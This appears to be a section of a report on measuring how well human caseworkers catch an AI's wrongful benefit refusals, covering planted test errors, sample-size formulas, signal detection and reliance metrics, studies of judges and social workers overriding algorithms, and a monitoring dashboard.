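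**The mix of planted errors** should match the way the AI fails, so it could follow the proportions in the office's count of 100 wrongful refusals. The office can plant extra errors of a rare but serious type and then weight each type by its actual share of the AI's errors when it calculates the overall catch rate.

Some of the office's planted errors should be omissions, such as a document that the AI overlooked or a condition missing from its rationale. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. The study tested AI systems, but people also have trouble noticing what is missing, as the readers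 did when an AI failed to mark a cancer.

Planted errors should usually be of **moderate difficulty**. An error that everyone or nobody catches cannot show which reviewer or screen is better. The kind of error also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. People who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it. An employer who tested reviewers only with visible failures would have learned little about this problem.

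With numerical outputs, the size of the error also matters. Yin and colleagues point out that a careful worker may reasonably accept a very small error, while a very large one is obvious without checking. An income figure that is €3 too high and doesn't change the decision is therefore a poor test, as is a monthly wage of €265,000.

An office can compare screens well by planting errors of moderate difficulty, but the resulting catch rate will not reflect how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. To estimate that, the office needs a random sample of the AI's real errors, including the very easy and very hard ones.

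The right answer to a planted file has to be beyond dispute. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with known answers as a way to monitor people who label data for AI systems. Its theory implies that such questions should have highly certain answers and the same format as the ordinary ones. In its experiments, questions chosen this way were better at revealing how people were working than the usual survey check, an item that tells people how to respond. The office could have two experienced caseworkers judge each planted file separately, and use it only if both reach the same answer for the same reason.

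### Matching right outputs

The office also needs test files on which the AI is right, because a caseworker who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The most informative of these files closely resemble the ones with planted errors.

For example, one file contains a payslip with €2,250 of basic pay and €400 of back pay, and the AI wrongly recommends refusal. In the matching file, the payslip shows €2,650 of basic pay, and the same recommendation is right. The office should present the two files weeks apart, with different names and slightly different layouts. Over many pairs, a caseworker's answers show how they are reviewing the AI's recommendations.

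| Wrong refusal | Matching right refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged | Accepted | The caseworker found the mistake |
| Challenged | Challenged | The caseworker distrusts all refusals of this kind |
| Accepted | Accepted | The caseworker missed the mistake or did not check |
| Accepted | Challenged | The caseworker misunderstands the rule |

*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes tests planned for the US Federal Aviation Administration of a scanner that automatically flagged possible explosives. A screener then decided whether each alarm was real, a task very close to reviewing an AI's output. The plan called for planting both bombs and false alarms, then comparing how screeners judged the planted false alarms and the ones the scanner produced itself. If screeners were more likely to call the planted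 ones suspicious, something about them must have looked staged.

The office can make the same comparison. If caseworkers challenge 3% of ordinary correct outputs but 15% of the correct outputs planted as matches, they may have noticed that the planted files are tests. But the matches may just be harder than average, so the office should compare them with ordinary files that involve the same kind of payment.

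Someone also has to decide what counts as a catch. A caseworker might challenge the planted refusal because of the applicant's address, which is correct, and never notice the back pay. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, compares each review with a record of the planted error. Three AI judges decide by majority whether the review identified the error, and they were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 judgements. The benchmark also includes copies of papers with no planted errors. Because these can still contain other errors, a further step checks whether the problems that reviewers raise about them are clearly mistaken. Caseworkers in the benefits office already cite a page and a rule for each decision, so a manager could check most catches in a few seconds.

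### Keeping planted errors away from real decisions

If a planted error reached an applicant, the office would have deliberately caused a wrongful refusal. In the Claude Code experiment, Anthropic avoided the equivalent danger by changing only the text of the prompt. Airports remove the projected weapon and show the bag again, so the screener still has to clear the real bag.

The office can plant errors more safely in copies of closed files than in live files. Each copy should have an invented name and reference number, and the software should send the caseworker's decision to a test log that is not connected to payments or letters. If the office alters a recommendation on a live file, the applicant has to wait while the test runs. The false recommendation may also have influenced the caseworker's opinion, so a colleague should make the real decision.

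The system that sends letters should have its own list of test files and take no action on any of them. If it cannot read the list, it should hold all letters until it can. Before the first test, staff should run several planted refusals through the whole process and confirm that the system sends no letters for them.

A test file can have real effects even if its decision is never issued. For example, a diligent caseworker might put the file on hold and phone the employer to ask about the back pay. The software should reveal that the file is a test as soon as the caseworker tries to contact anyone, and record the attempt as a challenge. The office should also keep test files out of its performance statistics and out of any data it uses to train the AI, because the AI could learn from the planted mistakes.

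Only a few people should be able to see the list of planted errors, and the caseworkers' team leader should not be one of them, because he or she might accidentally give a hint.

### Telling staff about the tests

The screeners in the airport study knew that projected images were being used to measure their performance, whereas Anthropic's testers did not know what their study was measuring. In Britain, *Human review*, guidance from the data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for ensuring that reviewers' input is meaningful, but leaves open how much staff should know in advance.

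An office should tell caseworkers that the queue contains planted errors, roughly how many, what it will do with the results and how long it will keep them. Secret tests might measure ordinary attention more accurately for a few weeks, but caseworkers would eventually find out, and the deception could make them less willing to report mistakes openly. Caseworkers should not know which files are tests or when the next one will appear, so it helps to vary the gaps between tests at random. Cormier and Fobes planned an average of one planted image per 75 bags in their pilot, with the gap varying between 50 and 100.

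Announcing the tests will probably make caseworkers more careful, and so will the planted errors, because they make wrong outputs more common. If 5% of the files are planted errors and the AI is wrong on 4% of the rest, the share of wrong outputs in the queue rises from 4% to almost 9%. The office is therefore measuring the catch rate with testing in place. It needs that figure if the tests continue, but caseworkers may catch a smaller share of errors once the tests stop.

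Caseworkers should get the same credit for time spent on a planted file as on a real one. They should also be able to dispute the official answer, and if they are right, the office should remove the file from everyone's score. Random assignment keeps one person from getting all the hard files. Even with these rules, the office should not penalise anyone until the score is reliable enough, which would take more than half a year based on the airport's figures.

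Buser and colleagues mention that when the system immediately reports that a suspicious item was not a projection, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A caseworker who challenged a refusal and saw "not a planted error" could make the same mistake and drop a correct challenge. The office could instead wait until a caseworker has closed all the day's files, then show which were tests and what the right answers were. This would lose some of the benefit of instant feedback, but caseworkers would still learn from the files while they remembered them.

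### Retiring planted errors that reviewers recognise

Reviewers who see the same planted error twice may remember it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a 2021 paper on people who do small online tasks, notes that workers flag questions with known answers when the pool is so small that the questions repeat. Cormier and Fobes planned to test for this by showing screeners eight images from three weeks earlier and eight new ones, and asking which they had seen before.

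Reviewers may also recognize a planted case from clues outside the file. For their 2022 paper, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether a noise from the computer or a slight delay ever revealed that an image was projected, and none had noticed such a clue. A benefits office should ask its caseworkers about clues too, since they could easily spot a missing email history or a reference number out of sequence.

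Even imperfect recognition of planted errors can weaken a test, but it doesn't automatically ruin it. Yin and colleagues argue that a planted error still encourages careful work if recognising it takes the same checking as finding a real error. This holds if a caseworker has to compare the payslip with the rule before suspecting a test, but not if the file's name is enough to identify it.

The simplest protection is never to show a planted error to the same person twice. At six a week, each caseworker would need 312 a year, and the office could show both caseworkers the same set. The AI makes about 40 errors a week, so the office should be able to find enough if it searches beyond the errors its caseworkers catch. It should give each planted error to people who did not work on the original file.

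The office should also retire a planted error if:

- nearly everyone catches it, so that it no longer separates good checking from poor checking;
- a rule change has made its official answer doubtful;
- an update has stopped the AI from making that kind of mistake.

To check for leaks, the office can compare how often caseworkers catch planted errors that have been in use for months with how often they catch new ones of the same type. If they catch 80% of the old errors and 50% of the new ones, they have probably been discussing the old ones. The airport could not tell whether its scores were rising because of skill or familiarity with the tests, and a steady supply of new test files would have helped.

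### Comparing two review screens

Planted errors are most useful for finding out whether a change to the review works. Suppose a benefits agency wants to compare its current screen, which shows the AI's recommendation and rationale first, with one that shows the rule and the payslip first. It randomly assigns half its caseworkers to each screen. Both groups get the same planted errors and matching correct outputs, at the same rate, with the same daily targets and feedback. Whoever decides whether a challenge identified the error should not know which screen the caseworker used.

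The agency should calculate in advance how many planted errors it needs. If the current catch rate is *p*₁ and it wants to detect a rise to *p*₂, the number for each group is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.84 gives the trial the conventional 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power) and 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none (5% significance). If the catch rate is 14%, close to the rate in the Claude Code experiment, and the agency hopes to double it to 28%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.322 / 0.0196, or about 130 planted errors per group.

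That would be enough if each error went to a different caseworker. When one person reviews several, their results tend to be alike, because a careful caseworker will catch many of them and a careless one few. The agency has to multiply the number by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*

where *m* is the number of planted errors per caseworker and *c* is the correlation between results from the same caseworker. With 10 errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs about 245 planted errors per group, or 25 caseworkers. The table shows how much the answer depends on the size of the improvement.

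| Catch rate | Independent errors per group | Errors per group, 10 per caseworker | Caseworkers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% to 28% | about 130 | about 245 | 25 |
| 50% to 70% | about 90 | about 170 | 18 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 | about 730 | 73 |

Giving each caseworker more planted errors only partly makes up for having fewer caseworkers. With 50 errors each instead of 10, the first trial in the table would still need 16 caseworkers per group, and it would need at least 13 however many errors were planted.

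The assumed correlation of 0.1 may be too high, judging by the airport data. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of only about 0.02 between single images, and the trial would need 16 caseworkers per group instead of 25. But those screeners had all passed the same selection, training and certification. Caseworkers may differ more, which would make the correlation higher. If it were 0.1, individual scores would reach a reliability of 0.7 after only about 21 planted errors. The agency could estimate its own correlation in a pilot, then use it to decide how many caseworkers the trial needs and how many planted errors are needed to score each one reliably.

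An office with two caseworkers cannot run this trial, because one careful person in either group would decide the result. Instead, the software could choose a screen at random for each file, so that both caseworkers use both screens. Differences between the two people would largely cancel out. The office would need about 260 planted errors in total, which would take 22 weeks at 12 a week. However, habits can carry over between screens. A caseworker who learns from the new screen to look for back pay will probably look for it on the old one too, which would make the new screen seem less useful than it is. The result would also apply only to those two people.

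Either trial must also measure false challenges. Suppose the new screen doubles the catch rate from 14% to 28% but also raises the false-challenge rate from 3% to 6%. In a week with 40 wrong outputs and 960 right ones, caseworkers would catch about 6 more errors and challenge about 29 more right outputs. If they overrode the AI every time they challenged it, the new screen would add far more errors than it removed.

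By the same formula, detecting a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 745 right outputs per group, before adjusting for several files per caseworker. Planting that many would be wasteful, but the ordinary queue already contains them. The office can have someone check every challenged file, count the mistaken challenges and divide by the approximate number of right outputs, which is about 96% of ordinary outputs. In 22 weeks, the two caseworkers would review more than 4,500 ordinary files, which is more than enough. The matching right outputs are still useful for testing whether caseworkers can tell a wrong refusal from a right one that looks almost the same.

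## Measuring whether reviewers challenge the right decisions

An office can assess its reviewers using files whose right answers it knows, either because it planted errors in them or because it checked a sample. The challenge rate, which is the share of recommendations a reviewer overrides, is the easiest figure to calculate but the least informative. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. Reviewer A corrects 30 errors and overturns 20 right answers. Reviewer B corrects 5 errors and overturns 45 right answers. Both have a challenge rate of 5%, but A's final decisions contain 30 errors (10 missed and 20 introduced), while B's contain 80 (35 missed and 45 introduced), twice as many as the AI made on its own.

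### Measures that separate the two reviewers

The catch rate and the false-challenge rate both show the difference, and so does a third ratio:

*share of overrides justified* = *wrong outputs overridden* / *all overrides*

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 12.5% |
| False-challenge rate | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Share of overrides justified | 60% | 10% |
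| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.71 | 0.53 |
| Bias (*c*) | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Errors after review | 30 | 80 |

Reviewer B does better than chance but still does harm, because so few of the AI's answers are wrong.

The share of overrides justified is the easiest of the three to measure because the office only has to check the 50 overrides, whereas the catch rate requires it to know about the errors that nobody challenged. For a yes-or-no decision where both mistakes do equal harm, the break-even condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. If accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one, the share must exceed 1 / (1 + *k*). With *k* at 10, that is about 9%, and even Reviewer B would do slightly more good than harm. But the share doesn't account for missed errors, so a reviewer who overrides only five glaring mistakes and lets the other 35 through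 still scores 100%.

The last two measures in the table before the error count come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. It assumes that every file makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, that wrong outputs do so more on average, and that the reviewer challenges whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones, in standard deviations. Bias is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. The formulas are:

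*d′* = *z*(*catch rate*) − *z*(*false-challenge rate*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*catch rate*) + *z*(*false-challenge rate*)]

Here *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. For Reviewer A, *d′* is 0.67 − (−2.04), or 2.71.

The two numbers call for different remedies. With an AI error rate of *p*, the threshold that does the least harm is:

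*best c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k* × *p*)] / *d′*

If wrong acceptances and wrong overrides do equal harm, Reviewer A's best threshold is 1.17. A currently challenges too readily, and overriding only the 28 or so most suspicious files could reduce the remaining errors from 30 to about 23. If wrong acceptances do ten times as much harm, the best threshold is 0.32, and A should override more than now. Reviewer B's best threshold with equal harm is about 6, which means almost never overriding. B can hardly tell right outputs from wrong ones, so telling B to be more or less sceptical can do little good. B needs better evidence or training.

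*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as a signal detection task. It lists reasons why people fail to notice relevant cues, including poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation or training. Any of these would lower *d′*, and the office has to investigate to find out which one did.

The model assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, which may not hold. The formulas also break down if a reviewer catches all or none of the errors, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of challenges and 1 to each total. Small samples are a bigger problem, since a catch rate of 75% from 40 wrong outputs is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%.

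### Answers before and after the AI's advice

A catch rate doesn't show how the AI changed the reviewer's mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that a person who accepts right advice may have recognised that it was right, or may simply have had the same answer already. They therefore compare the reviewer's first answer with the final one, and count only files on which the first answer differed from the AI's:

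*relative AI reliance* = *wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer* / *all wrong first answers where the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance* = *right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer* / *all right first answers where the AI was wrong*

In the earlier example of required first judgements, caseworkers disagreed with the AI on 108 files. They were right on 24 and kept 21 of those answers, so their relative self-reliance was 87.5%. The AI was right on the other 84, and they switched to its answer on 77, a relative AI reliance of 91.7%. Both figures are high, but 26 final decisions were still wrong. In 16 of these, the caseworker and the AI had both made the same mistake, and the two measures leave such files out. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them deliberately, because when the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all the same, nobody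 can tell whom the reviewer relied on. An office that cares about the final decision has to count these errors separately.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten used the traditional approach, which measures only whether the final answer followed right or wrong advice. Another ten used the paired measures. The remaining two used the "dominance" approach, which measures whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. It classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including shared mistakes. It measures influence with odds ratios instead of proportions (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024).

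The same behaviour can produce very different overreliance rates depending on the definition. Under the traditional approach, the caseworkers in the example had a rate of 47.5%, because they accepted 19 of the AI's 40 wrong answers. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines overreliance as the number of right first answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the same caseworkers had a rate of 2.8% (3 out of 108). Anyone comparing products or studies should check the denominator first.

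Eight of the 22 experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure shows whether people agreed or switched at the right times. Even an overall score that accounts for correctness can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will improve the overall score. Results should therefore always be reported separately for right and wrong outputs.

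### Relying too much, or on the wrong files

A reviewer can follow the AI about as often as they should and still choose the wrong files. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these problems by comparing the reviewer with an ideal one who makes the best possible use of the information. They work out four scores:

- *R*₀, from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better;
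- *R*, from an ideal reviewer who picks the better answer on each file;
- *R*ₘ, from an ideal reviewer who has to follow the AI as often as the real one does;
- *B*, the real reviewer's score.

The losses are then:

*reliance loss* = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

*discrimination loss* = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In the same example, always following the AI gives 960 right decisions. If the documents could settle every disagreement, an ideal reviewer would reach 984, because only the 16 shared mistakes would remain. The table compares the caseworkers who checked the documents with others who chose between the two answers roughly at random.

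| | Checked documents | Chose almost at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers kept (of 24) | 21 | 6 |
| Wrong first answers kept (of 84) | 7 | 18 |
| Followed the AI when they disagreed | 74% | 78% |
| Errors after review | 26 | 52 |
| Reliance loss | 17% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 25% | 150% |

The second group followed the AI exactly as often as the ideal reviewer would but made twice as many errors as the first group. Asking them to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem.

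Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that nearly all of the participants' loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Participants also relied on the AI somewhat too much overall, which the original paper suggested was why explanations had failed to improve results, but this reduced their performance very little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal reviewer would barely have improved on the AI, so the study could not have shown people adding much.

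When every file is different, the method's main estimate exaggerates how much reviewers could improve. The researchers cannot observe how an ideal reviewer would judge each file, so they assume that this reviewer knows the answers in the data. A more cautious estimate supported their conclusions, but an office should treat the ideal score as an upper limit that its reviewers may never reach.

### Signs in the review log

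Only a small share of the cases in any queue have known answers, so offices also look at the records that every review leaves. According to Raees and Papangelis, experiments "barely measure" how people engage with the steps meant to make them think, so there is little evidence on how well such records predict reviewers' accuracy.

**Review time** is most useful for detecting checks that did not happen. If careful caseworkers need 12 minutes for a file, a caseworker who approved one in 20 seconds did not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a check did happen, since the caseworker may have been on the phone. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the raters who took longest were not clearly more accurate than those without AI. Averages can also hide skimming, because a caseworker who spends one minute on half the files and 23 minutes on the rest averages 12. The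 share of files reviewed in less than a tested minimum time is more useful than the average, provided the office resets that minimum whenever a better interface makes genuine checks faster.

If the screen hides the payslip until the caseworker clicks on it, a log without that click is a clear warning that the caseworker may not have checked it. A click doesn't show that they read or understood the page. The office should count clicks on source documents separately from clicks on AI explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, and people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This may be because people who were already sceptical were more likely to look for evidence. People's reported reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed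 with the AI, so surveys may be a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

**Written reasons** help if someone can check them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of doctors overriding medication warnings. The most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Stock phrases like these reveal little, so the office could check ten reasons a month against the cited pages. If the page doesn't support the reason, the caseworker may have copied it or misunderstood the rule.

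**Agreement between reviewers** needs a correction for chance. Two caseworkers who each challenge a random 5% of files will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

If two reviewers each challenge 50 of the same 1,000 files and 20 of those overlap, they agree on 94% of files, but kappa is only 0.37. Low agreement suggests that a rule is unclear or that at least one reviewer is guessing. High agreement may mean that both are right or that both make the same mistake. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, people judging whether overrides were appropriate agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. Because they used the same written criteria, their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were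 right.

**Drift over a shift** can reveal tiredness or habituation, like the falling refusal rate in the Claude Code experiment. But a lower challenge rate in the afternoon may only mean that easier files arrive then. The office should put files in random order and compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch early and late in the shift. It should also look for drift after unusual events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a study of bail judges who heard a case in which someone awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The less accurate judges' release rate for other defendants then fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The more accurate judges showed no such change.

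The responses in the log can differ from what people actually decided. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many physicians who had apparently accepted a warning later re-entered the same prescription. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A benefits office should likewise check whether caseworkers reopen files soon after accepting the AI's answer.

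### When only one decision reveals the outcome

Measuring overrides in real use is harder than measuring them on test files, because people often learn the outcome of only one of the two possible decisions. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Comparing only the defendants who were released gives a biased answer, because judges decide whom to release based partly on information that researchers don't have.

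A benefits office has a milder version of the problem. Suppose it refuses 300 people, 30 appeal and 12 win. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if nobody else was entitled to benefits, to 94%, if everyone who didn't appeal was entitled. But unlike a judge predicting future behaviour, the office can take a random sample of refusals and investigate each one fully, because eligibility depends on facts that already exist.

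Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large US city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. They first assumed the best and then the worst about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This told them almost nothing, since anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges might have been less accurate than the algorithm. They learned more by using the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges therefore released defendants similar to some of those whom strict judges detained, which showed how such people behave when released. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, 14% commit misconduct under judges who release 70% of them, 16% under judges who release 80%, and 18% under judges who release 90%. Extending a straight line through these figures suggests a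 misconduct rate of 20% if judges released everyone with a low score.

The researchers used estimates like this to work out how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They made the comparison at each judge's own release rate, since a strict judge could otherwise look accurate just by releasing few people. The difference is:

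*effect of the judge's overrides* = *misconduct rate under the judge* − *misconduct rate under the algorithm at the same release rate*

On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. These results depend on extrapolating to defendants whom few judges release, though several ways of doing so gave similar answers.

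Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, with similar defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by tracking override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. According to NBER, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

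### A randomised trial with a bail judge

Researchers can also work around missing outcomes by randomly choosing the cases in which reviewers see the AI's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either release people on a signed promise or require cash bail. The judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation in a random half of cases.

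Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700 on a promise, and 140 of them are rearrested while 560 are not. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 150 are rearrested and 570 are not. Because the halves are random, each contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released ten more of these people with the assessment, so ten fewer must have faced unnecessary cash bail. Ten more released people were rearrested, which leaves the total number of mistakes unchanged. In general:

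*change in mistakes* = *extra released people who are rearrested* − *extra released people who are not*

The court can calculate this change without any information about the people on cash bail, though it still can't calculate the total number of mistakes in either half. The method assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, judges told defendants their scores.

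*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the counts. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of 943 cases without the assessment and in 24.5% of 948 cases with it. So the recommendation had some influence, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. Following it in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it.

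This seems to contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues. But the places and tools were different, and the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, according to an account of its first analysis in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Angelova's team also held the release rate fixed and asked who ranked defendants better, while the trial tested the recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. An office should therefore find out whether its reviewers' overrides correct the AI's ranking or only its cut-off, because it can fix a bad cut-off without having reviewers override the AI case by case.

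Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk assessments have had modest effects at most and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. They describe a second obstacle, the omitted payoff problem. A judge passing sentence may depart from a risk score to deter crime or punish fairly, and a researcher who measures only reoffending will count that as a mistake. Bail is easier to study because the law usually limits judges to considering the defendant's risk. Most of the scores in this literature also come from simple statistical formulas that use a few facts about each person, and judges may have less to add to a modern AI that reads the whole file.

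### Records from outside the agency

In the child protection experiment by Grimon and Mills, hospital records provided an outcome for every child, whatever the agency decided. Teams of about five social workers decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random share of 4,681 reported families, the teams could choose to consult an algorithm that used past records to give each child a score from 1 to 20 for their risk of removal to foster care. They did so in at least 73% of decisions.

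Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams had access to the tool for their families. The number of investigations did not rise, either overall or among children with high scores. The teams got better at choosing which cases to investigate, apparently because the score summed up the family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. A manager who measured success by agreement with the score would have missed this improvement.

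The experiment tested the effect of access to the tool and had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that injuries fell.

Medical researchers more often ask experts to judge overrides from patients' records. In the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication warnings, and experts judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The override rate was a poor guide to quality here too. In one study, doctors overrode 78% of warnings about kidney function, and only 29% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, they overrode more than 80% of allergy warnings, and at least 94% of the overrides were appropriate. Most of the allergy warnings were unnecessary, so making doctors comply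 more often would have been the wrong response.

An office can use the procedure in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. A researcher and a physician assessed 300 overrides using written criteria, without knowing how often each doctor overrode warnings, and a third person helped settle disagreements. This kind of review can show whether an override was defensible on the evidence, but not whether the patient came to harm, which only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined.

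Average results can also hide unequal treatment. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes earlier research in Kentucky, where judges more often ignored recommendations for leniency when defendants were Black than when similar defendants were white. But in Virginia, judges who departed from a risk tool spared some young people the longer sentences it would have produced. An office should compare the quality of overrides across groups of applicants, since errors affecting one group could go uncorrected even if override rates are equal.

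### Targets and token challenges

A manager worried about rubber-stamping might require everyone to challenge at least 8% of outputs. Reviewer A, who had good grounds for 50 challenges, would then need 30 more. If A overrode 30 of the accepted outputs at random, all 30 would probably have been correct, because only 10 of the 950 accepted outputs are wrong. The errors left after review would rise from 30 to about 59, while the manager would see that the target had been met. A could do less damage by asking for evidence on 30 outputs and then accepting them, but at five minutes per reply, this would waste two and a half hours of a colleague's time.

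A maximum would cause the opposite problem, as the targets at NaviHealth may have done. Reviewers could just as easily game a target for the catch rate alone by overriding everything, or one for the false-challenge rate alone by overriding nothing. No published study seems to have tested the effect of setting a target for challenging AI outputs, so this is an argument from incentives. Signs of token challenges would include a burst at the end of the month, totals just above the target, identical wording, and many requests for evidence that the reviewer never opens.

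The office should show the challenge rate without a target and consider the catch rate alongside the quality of overrides. People who check overrides should not know who made them or how close that person is to any goal.

### A monthly dashboard

The benefits office could track seven measures for the whole team. Their thresholds assume 48 planted errors every four weeks, of which reviewers usually catch about 60%, and an error rate of about 2% among accepted outputs.

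| Figure | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Down 20 points in a month, or 11 between quarters | Find the commonest missed error and improve the evidence or checklist item for it |
| Share of overrides justified | Below the break-even share for that type of decision | Find the rule or document that caseworkers misread, and clarify it |
| Errors in 50 random acceptances | Four or more | Look for a model update or a new kind of file, and review recent similar cases again |
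| Files decided faster than the tested minimum | More than 5% | Check targets and staffing before speaking to any caseworker |
| Catch rate late in the shift, over a quarter | 16 points below the early rate | Shorten review sessions and measure again |
| Errors missed, by applicant group | More missed errors in one group over a quarter | Have someone judge a sample again with identifying details hidden |
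| Challenge rate | A sudden change or a burst at month-end | Compare it with the catch rate and the AI error rate |

The thresholds for catch rates are wide because, with only 48 planted errors a month, two months can differ by almost 20 percentage points by chance alone. If each of the seven figures had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur in about three months out of ten. Every first response is therefore a check or a change to the work rather than a penalty.

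Suppose the challenge rate falls from 5% to 3% in a month. If the catch rate on planted errors stays near 60% and the sample of acceptances contains only one error, the AI has probably improved, and the office can leave the reviewers alone. If the catch rate falls to 35%, the reviewers have probably stopped looking closely, and the office should check their workload and the late-shift figures first. If the catch rate holds but the sample contains five errors, the AI may be making a new kind of mistake that the planted errors don't include. The office should then add examples of it to the test files and recheck the month's acceptances.
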